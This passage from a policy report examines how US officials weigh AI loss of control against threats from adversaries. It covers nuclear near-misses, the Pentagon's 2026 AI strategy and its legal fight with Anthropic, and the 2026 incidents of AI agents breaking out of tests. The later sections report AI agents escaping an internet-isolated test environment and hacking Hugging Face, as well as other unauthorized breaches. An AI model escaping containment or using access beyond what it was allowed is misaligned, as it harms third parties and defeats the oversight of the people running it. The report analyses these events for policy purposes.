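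Officers were right to doubt these alarms, and some arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm is real is

(*a* × *d*) ÷ (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. These numbers are invented:

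| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real | Same, with a tenth as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day: 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| Severe crisis: 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

When tensions are low, even the improved system is wrong about half the time when it reports an attack. Operators who have watched it perform almost perfectly for years may well believe the report. In a crisis, the same false alarm seems to confirm what everyone already expects. AI that reduces false alarms would be an improvement, but it would give officers less practice in questioning alarms.

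A Pentagon list published in 1981 describes 32 serious accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. One went through most of its arming sequence, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

### Sagan's test of two theories

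No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no false alarm has started a war. This record might be due to good management or to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to find out which by testing two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology.

High reliability theory came mainly from researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power systems. They found that some organizations run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Leaders in these organizations put safety first and pay for backups. They train people constantly, let those closest to a problem act on it, and learn from mistakes.

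The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone can step in. Backups may make things worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.

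Sagan considered nuclear weapons a favorable case for high reliability theory. The US military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and its overall record fitted the theory well. But Perrow's theory also allows for long periods without a catastrophe, so the record alone couldn't show which theory was right. Sagan therefore used declassified documents and interviews to look for near-misses and learn how the military had reacted to them.

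He found many that outsiders had never heard of. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

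A few days later, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon and confused them.

A crash in 1968 illustrates Perrow's point about backups. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling above its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber. They expected to see the same thing in an attack, so the backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

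Sagan's findings about how the military learned from accidents are the most relevant to AI. The military ended routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash, and NORAD built a separate facility for testing software after the 1979 alarm. But the military tended to repair the part that had failed without asking whether the whole design was unsafe. Units had reason to keep quiet about near-misses because a report could end a career or embarrass a command. Investigators often blamed an operator when the system itself was at fault, and secrecy kept one command from learning about another's mistakes.

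Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because his group had described how some organizations achieve excellent records and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. Defenders of high reliability can also point out that someone caught every one of these errors in time. The near-misses can therefore support either theory, but the hidden ones are harder to explain away. Organizations can learn from mistakes only if people report them, so a military that conceals its near-misses lacks something that is supposed to make it reliable.

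### From fear to rules

The first safeguards were physical. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons deployed with NATO forces in Europe. Nobody could arm a weapon without the right code. The locks protected mainly against theft and unauthorized use, so engineers also developed devices to stop a fire or crash from triggering an explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a new weapon detonating accidentally in a nuclear explosion not exceed one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

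The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resisted locks because it feared they would delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the command had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. True or not, the story illustrates how easily a unit that cares most about being able to launch could defeat a rule meant to prevent accidental or unauthorized use.

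Recent US policy applies the same concern to AI. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it isn't a treaty, has no means of verification, and doesn't include Russia.

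The word "informing" extends the rule to the warnings and recommendations that worried the survey's respondents, because a human must then control every critical step that informs the decision. The joint statement with China covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still comply with it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a legal ban with the same gap. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would forbid AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. In their foreword to the survey, Shanahan and Reiner note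 that policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions, even as the military builds it into sensing, warning and decision support. The ban would make that policy harder to reverse, but it would do little about the risks that 62 percent of the nuclear respondents put in their top three.

Other parts of the draft might do more. One would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near-misses in military AI and autonomous weapons. Another would have the Pentagon study whether using AI weakens essential military skills, such as an officer's ability to recognize a false warning. Sagan's research suggests that the repository would work only if people could report their own mistakes without being punished and someone outside the unit read the reports.

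None of this is law yet. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July, Democrats blocked it on the Senate floor because they objected to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on July 22, and *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House leaders planned to attach a disputed voter identification measure to it. The next day, BillTrack50 (2026) recorded that the Senate had withdrawn the motion to take up its bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with a Senate bill that had passed only in committee.

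The AI rules did not cause the delay. The committee's Republican majority had accepted them into the base text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats. The rules would still have to be negotiated with the House. Liang reports that the House committee's version was less specific about AI and left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

### What carries over to other military AI

Nuclear planners can learn from decades of recorded near-misses, including a warning system failure in 1979. Military AI has a much shorter record, and much of it is secret. That record could grow quickly, though, because targeting and planning software will make many small mistakes long before it makes a catastrophic one. Sagan had to wait decades for some of his documents, but a military that fields new AI models every few months needs to find out much sooner what went wrong with the old ones.

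With nuclear weapons, there is also one clear act to forbid, the launch order, which is rare, momentous and easy to recognize. Most other military decisions lack such a clear boundary. The Senate draft, for example, would forbid AI in launch decisions outright, but for other lethal force it would require only "appropriate levels of human judgment," a standard that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes both provisions as bans, but a commander could comply with the second in many ways. A ban on one act is even less useful when decisions are handed over gradually, because no single step looks like giving up control.

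Rivals share the fear of nuclear accidents. A false alarm in Beijing could lead to a launch that destroys American cities, and the reverse is also true, so each country has an interest in the safety of the other's warning systems. Both governments can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without giving up anything they want. Their interests overlap much less on an AI that selects targets for drones. If the American version fails, US forces and nearby civilians suffer most, and China may benefit. Neither side has much reason to help the other avoid such a failure, and each may worry that it will lose a battle by being cautious.

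An AI agent that escapes control and spreads through computer networks would resemble the nuclear case more closely, because it could harm both countries whichever one built it. That is why the players in RAND's rogue-agent exercise wanted China's help. Officials would probably find it easier to agree on rules for such dangers than on limits for autonomous weapons. But they would first have to define what the rules forbid, and they would have far fewer near-misses to persuade skeptics with than in the nuclear case.

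Engineering standards are the hardest part to transfer to AI. Weapon designers could aim for a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of an accidental detonation because they could burn, crush and drop a weapon's components and work out how each one would fail. No one can yet calculate a comparable figure for a neural network in conditions its training did not cover.

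## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

US policy on AI is most cautious in nuclear command. For most other military uses, the Pentagon chose in early 2026 to move faster and drop conditions its leaders saw as obstacles. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that told senior leaders to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment." Few official documents come this close to ranking the two dangers. Less than two months later, Hegseth blacklisted the AI company Anthropic because it would not lift two limits on the use of its models.

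### The argument for speed

Hegseth expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future, and he thinks the side that learns and updates its systems fastest will win. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version is already behind. He therefore wants small teams to give systems to operators, gather feedback within days and fix what goes wrong.

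Part of this argument favors safety, since soldiers who try a planning tool in exercises will find faults that laboratory tests would miss. But people can learn from failures only if they notice and survive them. Someone will soon notice if a model misroutes supply requests, but the fault in a misaligned targeting model might not appear until a war.

Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk or define "imperfect alignment," and he may not have meant what AI researchers mean by it. Elsewhere in the strategy, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to policies that agree with one another, and in a large bureaucracy "alignment" can mean getting every office to consent. If he meant that, he was telling officials not to wait for consensus. CNAS criticized the line and took it to be about the aims of AI systems. That is the more natural reading in a document about AI models, but the sentence alone is weak evidence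 that the Pentagon's leaders considered misalignment and judged it the smaller danger.

Even if the sentence is true, it doesn't settle whether any particular test is worth the delay. In an invented example, falling behind China would do 100 units of harm and misaligned systems would do 20. A two-week test that adds 1 unit of harm through delay and prevents 5 would still be worth running.

### What Hegseth ordered

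The strategy starts seven "pace-setting projects." One, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project has a single leader who reports progress every month, and each had six months to give users a first demonstration.

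Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

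The strategy therefore keeps the tests that Congress requires by law, such as operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production. A language model that drafts strike plans may never count as a major weapon, so most checks on it would come from the department's own rules, which the board can waive.

Hegseth asked for criteria for "robust experimentation" and did not tell anyone to stop testing. But he set measures of the projects' speed, use and effect on the mission, and none for failures, near-misses or the times an operator had to overrule a system. The year before, he had cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

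### Earlier rules and the June memorandum

In February 2020, during President Donald Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable," requires that people be able to detect unintended behavior in a system and switch the system off. Hegseth did not repeal the principles. In the part of his strategy on "responsible AI," he objects to ideological "tuning" and to companies' limits on lawful military use, and he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, but he does not address reliability or human control.

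The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The military must get approval from senior officials before developing most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and again before fielding them. The directive also addresses AI accidents by requiring developers to test these weapons under realistic conditions and reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

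But the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to the more basic problem that people don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

In June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across defense and intelligence. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

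The June memorandum is also mainly about adopting AI faster, but it puts more emphasis on control than Hegseth's January strategy does. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable." The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which comes close to what AI researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must prioritize research on these properties. Defense and intelligence leaders had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

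The same memorandum is much more specific about suppliers than about malfunctions. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Many see this as a response to the fight with Anthropic, according to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but its public orders never use the term.

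The memorandum replaces one that President Joe Biden signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out. A framework issued with Biden's version banned some uses of AI, including removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may.

### What the intelligence agencies and Congress emphasized

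In their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies did not list loss of human control over AI as a threat.

That omission is weak evidence of what analysts believe, because the assessment deals mostly with foreign states and groups, and an analyst worried about an American model would have had no obvious place to say so. But scope doesn't fully explain the omission, since earlier editions covered pandemics and climate change, which no enemy directs. In his June memorandum, Trump kept the focus abroad by telling the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

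Congress wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AI well beyond today's, which Hegseth's strategy barely covers. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, three weeks before he signed the strategy, requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study where AI is heading, including AI that matches human abilities in every area, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. It must also track adversaries' progress, so the same officials will consider both dangers. Creating a committee doesn't limit what the department can field, however, and lawmakers often create one when they can't agree on a rule.

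### The contract and the two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military came to permit offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

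In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon AI contract within 180 days.

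At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite," but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

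Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

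### Whether Claude was reliable enough

Amodei's technical argument to the Pentagon was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not questioning the military's expertise.

The limit on surveillance had less to do with reliability. Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended, but its main concern was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. A model that worked perfectly would make that problem worse. This half of the dispute is therefore weak evidence of how anyone ranks loss of control against adversary threats.

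The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their public statements suggested. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In court, the government did not dispute that models such as Claude can act against their trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when the models work with little supervision.

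The Pentagon instead used the unreliability of AI as an argument against Anthropic. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable it during an operation. Yet he attributed the growing risk to the company's contract terms, its demand for an "approval role," its statements to the press and its questions about a military operation, none of which is a fault in Claude.

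Much of the government's technical case failed in the litigation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that a deployed model doesn't change on its own. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said its remaining concern was a lack of trust in the company.

Some judges nevertheless gave weight to the model's unpredictability. In *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg Government quotes Judge Gregory Katsas telling lawyers in May that "the model is still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box." Their point applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. If officials can't find harmful behavior that a vendor has hidden on purpose, they probably can't find similar behavior that arose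 by accident in training. The fear of sabotage in Michael's memo thus rests on the same premise as AI safety researchers' fear of misalignment. The 30-day target for fielding new models leaves testers little time to look for either.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument was about authority. Voters choose a president, Congress makes the laws and commanders answer for their troops' actions, while nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also has to know before a battle that the software will do what the law allows, because an air-defense crew with seconds to respond to a missile can't wait for a company's approval. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

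Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but an official planning a later operation might still have wondered whether the company would object.

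Anthropic could reply that its limits existed only on paper and never gave it a practical veto, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The appeals court saw a weakness in this argument, since Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A military that wants all new models within a month depends heavily on the choices of the companies that train them.

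Anthropic's strongest argument was that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a job it can't do safely, especially if the buyer is free to go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also had good reason not to rely on the word "lawful," because no federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite a few months later.

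These positions are partly compatible, because the government can insist on suppliers that accept its terms and a company can decline to be one. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond choosing a different supplier.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
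|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person," with no bad motive required, as the majority read it |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation still in force |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The court pointed to behavior that didn't fit a fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, the White House discussed working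 with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during the war with Iran. In September Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy of AI safety.

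Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive, subversive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also argues that Congress had different threats in mind, and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary.

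On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned several panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work.

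### The bills that followed

Several Democrats responded by trying to write limits into law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, who has worked for both the CIA and the Pentagon, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, kill without human authorization or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Senate committee's draft defense bill is less restrictive. It would ban AI in nuclear launch decisions but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to extend the ban to targeting. For other lethal force, it only repeats the directive's phrase about human judgment.

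Under a law like Slotkin's, neither Hegseth nor Amodei could base his case on who has the authority to set limits. The law would prohibit the two uses Anthropic objected to, so the company could accept the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording without giving up its limits. Hegseth could hardly object that a company was overruling elected officials, though he could still object that China has no such law. Lawmakers would then have to weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the threat from adversaries themselves.

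### What the record shows about officials' beliefs

The strategy and the sanctions came from a few political leaders, and many professionals appear to disagree with them. Both were public when practitioners answered IST's survey. Almost none strongly prioritized speed over safety, and more than half would ban weapons that kill without human authorization, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. Hegseth's position could be typical among professionals only if the sample were very unrepresentative.

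Former officials also supported Anthropic in unusual numbers. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs on its side. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter reported by Gizmodo calling the use of this power against an American company "a profound departure from its intended purpose." The letter mainly objected to the misuse of a law meant for foreign adversaries. Leon Panetta, another former CIA director, and other former officials backed the rehearing and argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. This support doesn't show that former officials rank loss of control above adversary threats. The signers were also self-selected, and serving officers could not easily have joined them.

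It is harder to tell what Hegseth and Michael believe. If speed had been their priority, removing a model with "exquisite" capabilities during a war would have been a strange choice, even with other suppliers available. The sanctions fit better with a determination to let no company limit what the military does. If Lin is right about the motive, the sanctions also reflect anger at public criticism. Neither court found that officials had compared the danger of misaligned AI with the danger from China and acted on the result.

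Hegseth's other decisions fit the strategy's emphasis on speed. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, officials set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could field autonomous weapons recklessly, but it could also give one commander clear responsibility for testing them. The Barrier Removal Board's records would be better evidence of how the department weighs AI loss of control against adversary threats, because they should show which tests officials waived, for which systems and why.

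## How security institutions responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems without being instructed to. Players in RAND's exercises had faced a far worse simulated version. Officials' responses to the real cases offer some evidence of whether events change how they rank loss of control against adversary threats. But the US government took its toughest action of the summer before any of these cases became public, and that action was about hostile use of AI.

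### The incidents

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the models got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. An investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face (findings linked in Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

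No enemy directed the models. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete their tests, and its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior. That makes the incident a case of misalignment. Whether it was also loss of control depends on the definition. The incident arguably meets the European Union's definition, because OpenAI failed to stop its models in time. But it doesn't meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people had a way to regain control. Hugging Face's staff detected and disrupted the attack.

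Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models breached other organizations' systems during security tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government didn't find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Australia is a close US ally, but if an American AI agent had breached a Chinese health database and Beijing had heard nothing about it for three months, it might well have suspected American spies.

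### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities." Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI or AI agents to hack, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Both instructions address the danger from hostile users.

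Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around a model's safeguards and use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws, which other public models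 could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The argument was about what a hostile user could do with the models and didn't address whether they might act on their own.

On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. It added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks and promised to give the government access to models before release and to share information on misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). These measures would make the models harder to misuse but would do much less to stop an agent from escaping one of Anthropic's tests.

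The withdrawal is some of the best evidence from 2026 of how the administration ranked loss of control against adversary threats in practice. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In June, the same administration took two leading American models off the market because foreign spies might use them. It was evidently willing to give up speed to reduce an adversary threat.

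But Lutnick may have had other motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government never published the order or its reasons, and that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over contract terms. Export law may also have shaped the stated reason. An official who wanted to stop a model because it disobeyed its developers would have trouble justifying the order under a rule about foreign military intelligence.

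### The voluntary framework

Trump's June order also called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

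The framework leaves out open models (those anyone can download), including China's Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It therefore covers what adversaries might do with American models and leaves the danger from China's own models to other policies.

Pre-release testing may miss incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A test of hacking ability measures how much damage a model could do, whether an enemy directs it or it acts on its own, so an obedient model and a misaligned one could get the same score. Pre-release access also comes too late if a model escapes while its developer is still testing it. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one, and OpenAI might never have submitted it for review.

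### Congress and the careless company

The incidents that became public in July drew a different reaction from Congress. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they raised concerns about both an AI system out of control and a careless company. They described models "autonomously attacking" Hugging Face and worried that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

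Even this letter touches on competition with China. Ogles and Ramirez pointed out that safeguards against misuse can also stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack. They cited a Business Insider article, *The Latest OpenAI Drama Made Chinese AI the Hero*. Victims of a hack may turn to Chinese models if American ones refuse to help them.

On August 10, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI, they warned that a "rogue AI model" acting "in defiance of human commands" could have serious consequences for national security (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). After OpenAI replied, Casar wrote again, this time emphasizing "significant security errors" by OpenAI and its software supplier,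 including poor isolation of the test environment.

Investigators of any such incident are likely to find both kinds of failure, because a misaligned model usually needs a weak barrier to do much harm. Officials who focus on the barrier will treat the incident as an ordinary cybersecurity failure, for which they already have agencies and rules. This is practical, but it could leave the company that trained the model to deal with the model's behavior.

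In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, calling its leaders' decisions "reckless" and asking who is liable "when AI goes rogue." Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have enough information to judge the safety of OpenAI's models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links this activity partly to the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly.

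By December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how well they fit the summer's incidents:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous model away from hostile users, but a rule about release might not cover a model still in internal testing.
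- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It comes closest to addressing what happened at Hugging Face.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### Britain's call for human control

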